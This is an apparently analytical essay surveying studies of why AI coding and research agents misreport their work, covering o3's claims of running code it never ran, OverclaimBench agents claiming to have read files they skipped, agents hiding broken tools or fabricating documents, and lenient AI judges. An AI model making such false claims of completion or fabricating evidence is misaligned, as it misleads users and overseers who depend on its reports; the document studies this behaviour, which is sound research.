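A filter for correct results can also let in runs where the agent skipped the work. *DataTrace* (2026) tests agents that have to find the root cause of a data fault. In some runs that passed the filter, the agent had taken a shortcut instead of gathering evidence for its answer. These made up 5.0% of all runs for GPT-4o-mini, 16.7% for GPT-5-mini and 26.7% for GPT-5. If the agent writes up such an answer as the result of an investigation, a model trained on that run learns to report work that nobody did.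 *DataTrace* has not tested how much these runs affect a trained model, but the rise from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 is worrying because developers tend to use their strongest models to generate training runs for other models.

### Improvised human details

Imitation could also explain some false claims that are too odd to look like lies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* collects users' complaints about OpenAI's o3. One user wanted to find somewhere to get oatmeal, and o3 claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds. Another asked for sources on a scholarship programme, and o3 cited private chats and in-person question sessions.

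A commenter on the post argued that at least some of this is improvised role-play. In the commenter's example, o3 said it had spent "a weekend" or "an afternoon" reading documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. No user would believe this, and o3 would gain nothing if one did, but a person given the same documents could have said it truthfully. The commenter concluded that o3 was playing a human character from very little information and filling in details as it went, much as a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) would. Another reader added that developers tell a model to speak as an AI assistant, but no text from before chatbots existed showed how such an assistant talks about its work, so the model draws on how people talk about theirs.

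The coding equivalent would be "I ran this locally and it works", which people commonly write in pull requests. An agent might write it for the same reason that o3 mentioned a weekend. False claims about *actions* could therefore arise without a motive or a mistake about the code.

A third reader objected that o3's behaviour is what one would expect from a model that had learned to satisfy other models grading its answers. A weekend of reading sounds thorough, so the claim may be useless to o3 in this conversation and still come from a habit that was rewarded in training. The claim's pointlessness is strong evidence against a deliberate lie, because a liar wants to be believed, but much weaker evidence against a rewarded habit. Some examples in Mowshowitz's post also don't look like improvisation. One user reported that o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should fabricate an answer to satisfy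 the user. The original commenter accepted that some cases do look like lying.

If imitation is the main cause, false claims should appear before any reinforcement learning. A base model given an agent's transcript to continue should sometimes end it with a false claim, and so should a model trained only on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen or weaken the tendency.

Some evidence from older models weakly supports this explanation. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs by GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in apps such as email and payments. Agents could record success or failure at the end of a run, and they recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs that Advani analysed. That figure excludes two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished. These models predate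 the current wave of reinforcement learning on long agent tasks, so that training can't be the only cause of false claims. But Advani doesn't separate the effects of preference training, demonstrations and the agents' instructions. A model trained only on demonstrations would be a much cleaner test.

### Three ways of not knowing

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes lies from mistakes by measuring a model's honesty separately from the accuracy of its beliefs. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. The benchmark isn't about coding agents, but if the same holds for them, giving them better knowledge of their own work would prevent only the false reports they believe to be true.

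An agent might not know whether its code is right, what happened earlier in the run, or why it did what it did.

**Whether the code is right.** *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) compares an NVIDIA model before and after extra reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Claude agents read 30 pairs of attempts at tasks that only the further-trained model had solved. In 8 of the 30 failures, the original model had checked its work but the checks missed the error. In one case, it had to make a chat application read its login settings from the stable version of a field, but the name it looked up belonged to the older, unstable version. The model ran the existing tests, the type checker and the linters, which look for common coding errors, and reported that the change was verified. None of these checks tested the new field, and both hidden tests for it failed.

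The further-trained model made the same mistake on this task, but then wrote a temporary test for the new field, saw it fail and fixed the code. Across the benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2, the share of attempts in which the model wrote a test or scratch file of its own rose from 14.3% to 32.6%. The training rewarded a run only if every hidden test passed, which made careful checking worthwhile. So reinforcement learning on tests may well reduce false claims made unknowingly, even if other kinds of reward increase false claims made to look successful. A developer who saw no overall change after training could be seeing the two effects cancel out.

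An agent may make a false claim because it lost evidence it had seen earlier, for example when the harness shortened the history, or because it misread that evidence. *ResearchGym* (2026), which gives agents real AI research problems, describes a misreading that lasted thousands of messages. The agent was working on a method for training game-playing or control systems, where a higher "return" is better. It predicted that "Returns should improve substantially" when they were near zero. Much later it wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when the average return was about 17, against 3,395 for the standard method. It made both statements after changing code or launching a job, not after testing anything. *ResearchGym* suggests that agents commit to an approach early and then treat later steps as confirming it, blaming poor results on the settings or on too little training. The agent could have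 read the evidence correctly, so this is hard to call simple ignorance.

A model may have no access to the reasoning behind its own earlier answers. The best-known discussion of this is Transluce's *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025. Transluce tested an early version of o3 that had no tool for running code, yet often claimed to have run some. Asked for a random prime number, o3 gave a number and said it had tested it in Python. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 attributed the mistake to a copying error, then said it had lost the real prime when it closed the Python session. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. Transluce found that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models made false claims about running code more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did.

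Transluce offered four hypotheses that could apply to any language model: hallucination left over from pretraining, reward hacking, sycophancy, and a mismatch between training with tools and testing without them. But these don't easily explain why the o-series models were worse, so Transluce added two more. One was that reinforcement learning on final answers rewards guessing, an incentive that Kalai and colleagues later analysed. Pretending to run code might also have helped the model get some training problems right. The other was that the o-series models reasoned before each reply, but that reasoning was missing from the prompt on the next turn. On this hypothesis, when a user asked how o3 had found its prime, o3 no longer had the reasoning it was asked about and had to make up a plausible story.

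Discarded reasoning explains o3's later excuses better than its original claim. When o3 first said that it had tested the number in Python, it still had its reasoning for that turn, and no Python session had taken place. A model that has lost its reasoning could also say that it doesn't know how it got the answer, so something else must make an invented story more likely than that admission. Either imitation or reward could do this. OpenAI blamed its graders, which is a version of the reward explanation.

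Losing access to earlier reasoning should matter less for coding agents than it did for o3 in conversation. An agent's reasons for deleting a test may be missing from its prompt, but the record of the deletion is usually still there.

### Why ignorance alone doesn't favour good news

Suppose that 35% of an agent's solutions are correct, and that its own checks pass every correct solution and half of the wrong ones. The agent writes "it works" whenever its checks pass. This happens in all of the 35% of runs with a correct solution and in half of the other 65%, so the share of these claims that are false is

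$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.5}{0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.325}{0.675} \approx 0.48$$

The agent is sincere and reports its checks accurately, but its claim is false about 48% of the time. The quality of the checks depends on how often they accept correct solutions (here 100%) and how often they catch wrong ones (here 50%). *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for the tests that coding agents write, measures both rates.

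Uncertainty about whether the code works doesn't by itself explain why an agent would claim that it does. In this example, an agent that knew how weak its checks were could do the same calculation and report that the checks pass but the fix has an almost even chance of being wrong. Ignorance alone should also produce errors in both directions, with some agents reporting that working code is broken. Another cause is needed to explain why the errors are mostly false claims of success.

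One possible cause is checks that are biased towards passing. If an agent misunderstands the task, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests which a model writes after faulty code often copy the fault, so the faulty code passes them. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), summarising this line of work, reports that the effect lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14% on small programming problems. If the agent in the example caught only 14% of its wrong solutions, about 61% of its sincere claims would be false, and 56% of all its runs would end in a false claim. The imitation example gave 62%, so two quite different causes can produce nearly the same headline rate.

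Agents also choose checks that are unlikely to expose their mistakes. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked agents to write programs that grade other agents' solutions, and examined 16 of these graders that imposed conditions the task didn't justify. In 8 of the 16 cases, the agent had tested its grader only on solutions that already met those conditions, so the tests passed without exposing the problem. *VerifierBench* calls this "confirmatory self-testing". A stricter standard for testing a bug fix requires a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. But *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) points out that during an ordinary run nobody tells the agent to meet this standard, and the agent decides what to test and when.

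The decision to stop can add a bias even if the checks have none. Suppose that half of an agent's attempts are correct and that its check gives the wrong answer 20% of the time in each direction. If the agent makes one attempt and reports the result, 10% of its runs end in a false "it works" and 10% in a false "it doesn't work". Now let it try again whenever the check fails, with the same odds each time, and stop when the check passes. Every run ends in "it works", and 20% of these claims are false. The false bad news has disappeared, because the agent treats a failed check as a reason to keep working and a passed check as a reason to stop. Most coding agents work roughly like this, which is usually sensible. (In this example, it also raises the share of tasks solved from 50% to 80%.)

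A well-calibrated agent would lower its confidence to account for both biases, so the explanation works only if the agent treats a passed check as proof of success or has learned to write "fixed" where "my tests pass" would be accurate. The agent might be overconfident, or it might have learned the wording from people's write-ups or from graders that favored it.

If ignorance is the main cause, false outcome claims should be common and false action claims rare, except in very long runs, where the agent may have lost part of the record. An agent that has just seen a decisive test fail should also stop claiming success. If it claims success anyway, ignorance doesn't explain the claim.

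## Observations of real coding sessions

Three studies of real coding sessions give rates for misleading reports of about 2%, 22.58% and 37.24%. Each study counts something different, so the rates do not necessarily conflict. The studies' data also overlap, because all three draw at least partly on SWE-chat, the public collection of logged sessions. Most of the agents in SWE-chat run on Anthropic's Claude models, so the rates are better evidence about Claude than about coding agents in general.

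### What the three rates count

The 2% figure comes from Transluce. Zhang used a language model judge to look for "overselling", meaning overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work. The judge marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, if there was evidence of malicious intent, or if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going straight to production. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. The combined rate is about 1.1%, so the 2% describes SWE-chat and not the whole collection of 8,600 sessions. The gap between the two groups is hard to interpret because they differ in their developers and tasks, and probably in their models.

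Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories for episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. A language model identified 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. In 22.58% of these, or about 3,640, the agent had misreported the state of its work. That percentage is a share of complaints rather than sessions. Even if each of the 3,640 episodes came from a different session, they would cover less than 18% of the sessions. The count excludes false claims that no developer noticed or complained about.

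The 37.24% figure is the closest measure of how often reports contain false claims. Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report of work from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports. One author compared each report with the record, and another verified the result. In 162 reports, they found at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. The reports averaged almost six checkable claims, and a single wrong count was enough for a report to be included in the 162, so a mostly accurate report can be among them. But 57 reports contained three or more contradicted or unsupported claims. Yang and colleagues say the figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

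| Study | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 3,627 Transluce sessions | 0.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreported work that a developer objected to | 16,118 episodes of visible objection | 22.58% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one contradicted or unsupported claim | 435 reports | 37.24% |

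These rates could all be true of the same sessions. Out of 1,000 SWE-chat sessions, there might be about 370 where a randomly chosen report contains an unfaithful claim, and about 18 with severe overselling. Most false claims would then not be severe by Zhang's standard.

### Whether the problem is growing

Tang and colleagues found that episodes of all kinds became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share involving inaccurate self-reports rose. Inaccurate self-reports could still have become less common. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages while that share rose from 20% to 25%, inaccurate self-reports would fall from 20 to 15 per thousand messages.

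The rise in the share of episodes involving self-reporting problems is uncertain. It is statistically significant when Tang and colleagues pool all the sessions, but not when they look at code-editor agents or command-line agents separately. Command-line sessions make up more of the later data, and self-reporting problems account for a larger share of episodes there (26.66%, against 20.36% in editors). Part of the rise could therefore come from the changing mix of tools.

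Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards may favour correct code and messages that announce completion, while honest reporting is harder to measure. The trend fits this suggestion, but it would also appear if models got better at writing code and their reporting habits, whatever their cause, stayed the same.

### Which claims were false

Yang and colleagues started their taxonomy with 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations and kept the cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They could classify 339 claims. In 69.3% of these, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. In 13.3% it misreported something in the record, such as a count or the result of a check, in 12.4% it gave a faulty technical explanation, and in 8.3% it credited real work to the wrong feature, source or version. A few claims fall into more than one category.

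The largest subtype of overstated success is overstated completeness, with 110 claims. In one case, a user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent updated a form and the server code, the build passed, and the agent reported, "All changes are in place." But the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and these still used plain text boxes. This is poor self-assessment if the agent never noticed those controls, but pressure to stop early is more likely if it saw them and left them alone. The agent's message would read the same either way, so one would have to check which files it had opened.

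In 71 claims, the agent promised behaviour that the code didn't deliver under at least one condition. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. But the page explicitly requested 100 results every time, so the new default never applied. Self-assessment explains this case best, because the agent had made the edit it described but misunderstood how the rest of the program used the limit.

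In the remaining 56 claims, the agent treats an intermediate result as proof that something works. The missing database tables and the plugin tested against a mock client, described earlier, are examples. Ignorance explains these claims less well, because the agent could see how little it had tested. Imitation fits better, since people usually write that a plugin will start normally only after starting it. The agent could also have learned the habit from graders or raters that favored confident conclusions over narrow ones.

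Only 13 of the 339 claims misstate whether or when an action happened, or what it changed. The self-assessment explanation predicts far fewer false claims about actions than about outcomes, but Yang and colleagues found their cases through user complaints, which would produce the same pattern. A user can find a broken feature by trying it, but has to read the log to find out that the agent never ran a test. If the two kinds of false claim were equally common, and users caught 40% of those about outcomes but only 5% of those about actions, false outcome claims would outnumber false action claims in the complaints by eight to one. Yang and colleagues also required the agent to have admitted the error, which narrows the selection further.

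Yang and colleagues labelled 40.28% of user messages about these problems as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Some of the dissatisfaction is probably annoyance at broken software, but the difference fits the assumption in the preference explanation that raters favour false good news only when they don't notice it is false.

### Claims checked without waiting for complaints

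Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final reports in SWE-chat with logs of the agents' actions, whether or not a user had objected. They checked 99 claims by hand and found several false claims about what an agent had done. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files. Another said it had created a pull request, but its log showed only commands for inspecting an automated test run and reading files. A third said it had pushed its changes, but its log ended with a status check.

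These cases count against the view that agents only misjudge their results, although the logs may be incomplete. Tang and colleagues excluded about 4,900 proposed episodes because the agent might have done the work somewhere the log didn't cover.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't say how common such claims are, because their automatic check failed validation. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, and it agreed with a human rater on only 56% of 99 claims (Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The model accepted 67% of these claims and the human accepted 36%. The model rejected 35.3% of claims across the whole collection, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from this figure. The human's 64% rejection rate isn't an estimate for the collection either, because they chose the 99 claims to cover each of the model's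 possible verdicts.

In the failed check, the model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human rejected (59%), even though it could consult the session's actions. This matters for the reward explanation because a grader this lenient would reward many false claims in training. However, the check used one fairly small model on a selected sample, so graders in actual training may do much better.

Their main result is that a report refers to only 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. This sounds like concealment, but it mostly reflects brevity. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Since the method matches each claim to at most one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions can't score above 7%. Reports left out slightly more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, but the difference was only 1.6 percentage points.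 (The abstract says there was no such link.)

They also tested whether agents report what they had planned instead of what they did. They reduced the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and computed

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both, in the same order but not necessarily next to each other. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log. Across 2,327 sessions, the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of about 0.55.

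Some of this correlation is built into the formula. If the agent carried out the whole plan in order, the log contains the plan, so the report can't share more with the plan than with the log, and the score can't be positive. The sessions where agents departed furthest from their plans are more informative because the formula doesn't guarantee a positive score there, yet the reports still tended to resemble the abandoned plan. An agent that writes its report partly from its plan would claim steps it had skipped, even if no grader rewarded it for doing so. But the six action types don't distinguish a test run from a file search in the shell, so the result doesn't show that any particular claim was false.

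### Comparisons with people

The imitation explanation raises the question of how often people's own write-ups are false, which nobody seems to have measured in a way that allows a fair comparison with agents. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a benchmark for spotting commit messages that don't match the code, notes that research on detecting such mismatches automatically is still limited.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests written by agents. Its score measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the agent changed the types of file the description mentions, and whether the wording suits the type of task. The score can't detect a false claim that the tests pass. It also missed 45% of the mismatches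 that annotators found in a validation sample, so 1.7% is probably too low even for the errors it targets.

Gong and colleagues then classified 432 descriptions that at least partly mismatched the code. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was describing changes the agent never made, and GitHub Copilot did this especially often. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that some of the descriptions may have announced planned work that never followed, which is misleading but isn't a report of finished work.

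Two studies use text similarity to compare agents' descriptions of code changes with people's. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people and found that the agents' descriptions were slightly more similar to the code. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents scored higher on messages for individual commits (0.72 against 0.68), while people scored slightly higher on summaries of whole pull requests (0.88 against 0.86).

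A description can score well on similarity and still be false, however. The agent that claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places would score well, because the code it changed was full of tooltips. Pham and Ghaleb's score for summaries compares the description with the commit messages, so an agent that made the same false claim in both would also score well. Ogenrwot and Businge looked only at merged pull requests, which leaves out many of the worst descriptions. In Gong and colleagues' data, projects accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others.

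In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) examined whether pull requests contain evidence that someone checked the change. They matched 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories and expected the agents' to show less evidence, but their tool found more for all four kinds of check it covered. However, the tool agreed with human labels only 4% to 60% of the time, depending on the kind of check, below the 80% they had required, and the two human raters barely agreed with each other. For unit tests, which were judged by a fixed rule instead of a language model, the difference was no longer clear after they adjusted for the size of the change, linked issues and included tests. Dautovi and Wu conclude that the model's judgements partly reflect how a pull request is presented.

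The closest thing to a human error rate comes from bug fixes. Yin, Yuan and colleagues found in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of sampled fixes in large operating systems were incorrect and affected users. Anyone who submits a fix implicitly claims that it works, so a model trained on such fixes learns from many false claims of success. These rates can't be compared directly with Yang and colleagues' 37.24%, which is the share of reports with any unfaithful claim, not the share of fixes that failed. They also don't measure how often people claim to have run tests they didn't run. *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022) found problems in about 44% of human commit messages, but these messages mostly lacked information and weren't necessarily false.

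A low human error rate wouldn't refute the imitation explanation, because a model could learn to announce success even from write-ups that were all true.

### Missing information about training

Session logs at best record which model was used, and never what its graders rewarded or which demonstrations it learned from. Comparing models doesn't solve this, because two models usually differ at every stage of training. Developers also choose different models for different work, which is why Zhang warns against comparing the models in the Transluce data. Tang and colleagues didn't compare models, partly because Claude models wrote 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses with a recorded model.

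Tang and colleagues assigned causes to their episodes, but only causes within the session, such as a vague instruction or an agent acting before it had read enough of the code. For 48.17% of the inaccurate self-reports, they could not identify even that kind of cause from the log. The logs also come from developers who chose to make them public, and Yang and colleagues point out that sessions whose results the developer abandoned may be missing from SWE-chat. Those sessions could include some of the worst failures.

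Logs are more useful for testing self-assessment because they show what an agent had seen before it wrote its report. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains far more of this material, with 635,886 sessions that include the agent's reasoning and every tool result. Nearly all of them come from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, so the mix of agents would be less of a problem. Researchers could compare the agent's reports after a test had visibly failed with its reports after weak tests had passed.

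## Benchmarks that compare an agent's report with its record

In a benchmark, researchers give many models the same tasks, know in advance what each task requires, and compare each report with a full record of the run. Logs of real working sessions are harder to use as evidence because it is often unclear whether the task was possible, and no two models do the same job.

### Reviews of files the agent never opened

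Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure false claims about reading files. In each of its five tasks, the agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The tasks are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a check of an infrastructure configuration (100), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221), a review of mathematical proofs (240) and a work plan based on a software team's backlog (519). All five are feasible because the tools work, the files exist, and each collection fits in the context window of every proprietary model in the test. The prompt asks the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

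Smyth and colleagues used a very lenient test, counting a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appears in no other file. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs in the proof collection, though it had seen only 57% of the lines. The run still counts as complete because the agent had seen part of every proof.

Twelve models did 1,140 runs, 20 per model on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. The agent explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't disclose the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them "in full". Claude Opus 5 said it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", after skipping 46.

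| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete: admitted the gap | Incomplete: did not disclose it | Incomplete: claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
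| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 14.9% | 22.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 9.8% | 56.1% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |

The language model Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the incomplete reviews into these three groups. Smyth and colleagues gave it the list of files the agent had not read, so it didn't have to work that out itself. It judged each review eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. This measures consistency, not accuracy, but the task was fairly simple. Most disagreements were about whether a vague report had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the unread files.

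The split between silence and explicit claims correlates closely with the harness. The Claude models and the four open-weight models (the two GLMs, Qwen and DeepSeek) ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and none left the gap undisclosed in more than 22.4% of incomplete reviews. Every model run in another harness did so in at least 30%. Claude Code's standing instructions may encourage agents to state their scope explicitly, or the open-weight models may have learned a style similar to Claude's from similar demonstrations. Either way, comparing explicit claims alone would make Grok-4.6's reports look far more honest than they are.

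The skipped files often mattered. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four serious defects in each collection, such as full card numbers that a billing service stored and returned. Reviews that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, against 32.4% for reviews that touched every file. Reviews that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), partly because many were proof reviews, where defects were hardest to spot. These rates pool tasks of different difficulty, so they don't isolate the effect of skipping files. But agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't.

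### Why miscounting is not enough

A claim to have read a file is an action claim, and the agent's own context contained the evidence against it. Misjudging whether its code works therefore can't by itself explain the false claim. The agent could still have lost count, since it is hard to keep track of 519 documents.

If agents made false claims because they lost count, they should make fewer of them when more of the material is unread. An agent that has read 215 of 221 files could easily miscount and report that it has finished, but one that has read a single proof out of 240 is unlikely to make that mistake. Smyth and colleagues found that agents claimed a complete review about as often after reading less than a tenth of the material as after reading nearly all of it. The amount agents read varies by task, so this is partly a comparison between different tasks. Even so, the result is hard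 to explain if miscounting is the main cause.

The self-assessment explanation could still account for a large gap between report and record if the tools cut off what the agent saw. If an agent prints a whole directory with a single command and the harness truncates the output, the agent may sincerely believe it has seen everything. But it would have to overlook the missing output, and this wouldn't explain cases where the agent opened files one at a time and stopped before reading them all.

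In a follow-up experiment with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often incomplete reviews misled the user in either family. This counts against poor self-assessment as an explanation, because better models should also be better at keeping track of what they have done. However, three models per family is a small sample.

Sycophancy in the narrow sense of echoing a user's view can't be the cause, because the prompts didn't express one. The agents could have learned a general tendency to write what raters prefer, since a complete review sounds better than a partial one. They could also be imitating human audit reports, which people usually write after finishing the audit.

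There is also weak evidence that the agents stopped early by choice. Opus 5 never used subagents (copies of the agent that take on part of the work) in the main runs, and it touched every file in 39 of 100. In the follow-up experiment, one set of prompts forbade subagents and told the agent to "carry out and synthesize all of the work yourself". Opus 5 then touched every file in 72 of 100 runs. The three GPT-5.6 models hadn't used subagents in the main runs either, and the number of runs in which they touched every file rose from 22 to 39, from 18 to 25 and from 41 to 53. Smyth and colleagues didn't set out to make this comparison, so something else may have differed between the two sets of runs. But if one sentence in the prompt caused these increases, the agents had been skipping files they could have read. This fits training that rewarded finishing early, though it doesn't explain why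 the agents then hid that they had skipped files.

OverclaimBench can't separate the reward, preference and imitation explanations much further, because Smyth and colleagues tested twelve fully trained models and didn't vary their training. The rates also can't be assumed to hold for ordinary work, because there are only five tasks, which Smyth and colleagues developed mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. They chose large, nested collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

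### Delegation and second-hand claims

The follow-up experiment was mainly about delegation. Each of the six models did 100 runs in which it had to use subagents and 100 in which it could not use them.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched per run, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
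| Incomplete reviews that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Incomplete reviews that claimed full coverage | 60.5% | 50.3% |

Delegation made the reviews much better, and the share of all runs that misled the user fell from about 46% to about 30% because more reviews were complete. When a review was still incomplete, the agent was no more likely to admit it. Among the Claude models, the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose significantly, and among the GPT models it stayed close to 100%.

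Delegation also changes what the main agent knows, so this result is not clear evidence that agents will mislead however much they have read. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if either the main agent or a subagent had seen part of it, but the main agent may have received only the subagent's summary. If a subagent skips three files and says that it read its whole share, the main agent will repeat a false claim that nothing in its own context contradicts. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. The gaps that remained in the delegated runs were also smaller on average, and therefore easier to miss. Poor self-assessment could thus explain part of the 93.8%, even though it fits the undelegated runs badly.

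### A faulty proof, restated correctly

An agent can also read a defect and fail to report it. To study this, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file from the proof collection and asked it to decide whether to approve the proof. One step was faulty because its condition was weaker than the one the standard argument needs. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the step with the correct, stronger condition and didn't mention the change. The argument is valid with that condition, so the restated version contained no error for the model to report.

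These approvals contained a second error, which a reader can spot without doing any mathematics. The model wrote that every step was justified and that it had checked the argument line by line, but the faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the text it was given. They present this as an interpretation and don't say how often it happened. If they are right, the model could have believed that the proof was sound. There was only one file, so a long context can't explain the error.

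This kind of false claim falls between imitation and poor self-assessment. The model describes the document it expects, based on what such documents usually contain. An agent finishing a review could misstate its scope in the same way, by describing the review that normally precedes such a brief. That would explain why the size of the gap made so little difference, since the expected review is the same whether the agent read one file or two hundred.

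### Tasks that cannot be completed

In OverclaimBench, the agent could always have avoided a false claim by doing the work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed that option by giving 11 models 200 tasks with broken tools, unhelpful files or documents that didn't exist. Most of the tasks involved finding and reading documents, not writing code.

When agents couldn't open the file they needed, they gave an answer without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-K2. In another set of tasks, the file was unreadable but a similarly named one was in the same directory, and agents used the substitute without saying so in 53.6% of cases. When the user asked for a document that didn't exist online, agents fabricated a local copy and presented it as the real one in 45.0% of cases. Guo and colleagues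 scored this last test leniently, counting an agent as honest if either its answer or the file contained any hint that the contents were made up.

In the case studies, the agents had usually received clear evidence of failure. One log contains the line "Dose found: None", yet the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Ignorance of the failure can't explain this. Guo and colleagues suggest a weaker version of that explanation, in which the agent treats a tool error as a minor glitch because the error appears as just another line of text, and carries on from what it already knows. That could explain a guess, but it's a poor explanation for creating a fake medical record and then analysing it.

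Guo and colleagues also tested how changing the instructions affected three models that often hid the problem. Many of the original tasks demanded a strict answer format, such as a single option from a list, which left no room to report a broken tool. Without the format requirement, the share of answers that hid the problem fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Some of what the benchmark counts as deception therefore comes from following a formatting rule, but all three models still hid the problem at more than half their original rates.

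Another variant included instructions not to guess or simulate and to report anything unusual. The rates fell from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%. These instructions gave the agent no new information about the broken tool, so in many of the original runs it must have been able to report the failure but didn't. The remaining cases are harder to interpret, because the agents may have a habit strong enough to override the instructions, or they may not have regarded what they did as guessing.

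Guo and colleagues attribute the behaviour partly to training that favours answers that look helpful and complete over answers grounded in evidence. This combines the reward and preference explanations. Their experiments don't test it, because they also changed only the tasks and instructions.

### Judges and confident closings

Besides the AppWorld runs discussed earlier, Advani studied 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, where an agent handles simulated customer-service requests and a program checks whether the database ended up in the right state. Agents ended 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs with a false claim such as "your refund has been processed". Advani also provides some evidence that language models score false claims above honest admissions when they grade runs.

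Advani asked five language models to judge a sample of the runs, using five different prompts. The measure was AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best combination of judge and prompt reached 0.64. The judges did no better when they received the full specification of the task. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, so the runs contained useful evidence that the judges failed to use. (The classifier had to learn from labelled examples, and did much worse when Advani moved it from airline tasks to retail or the reverse.)

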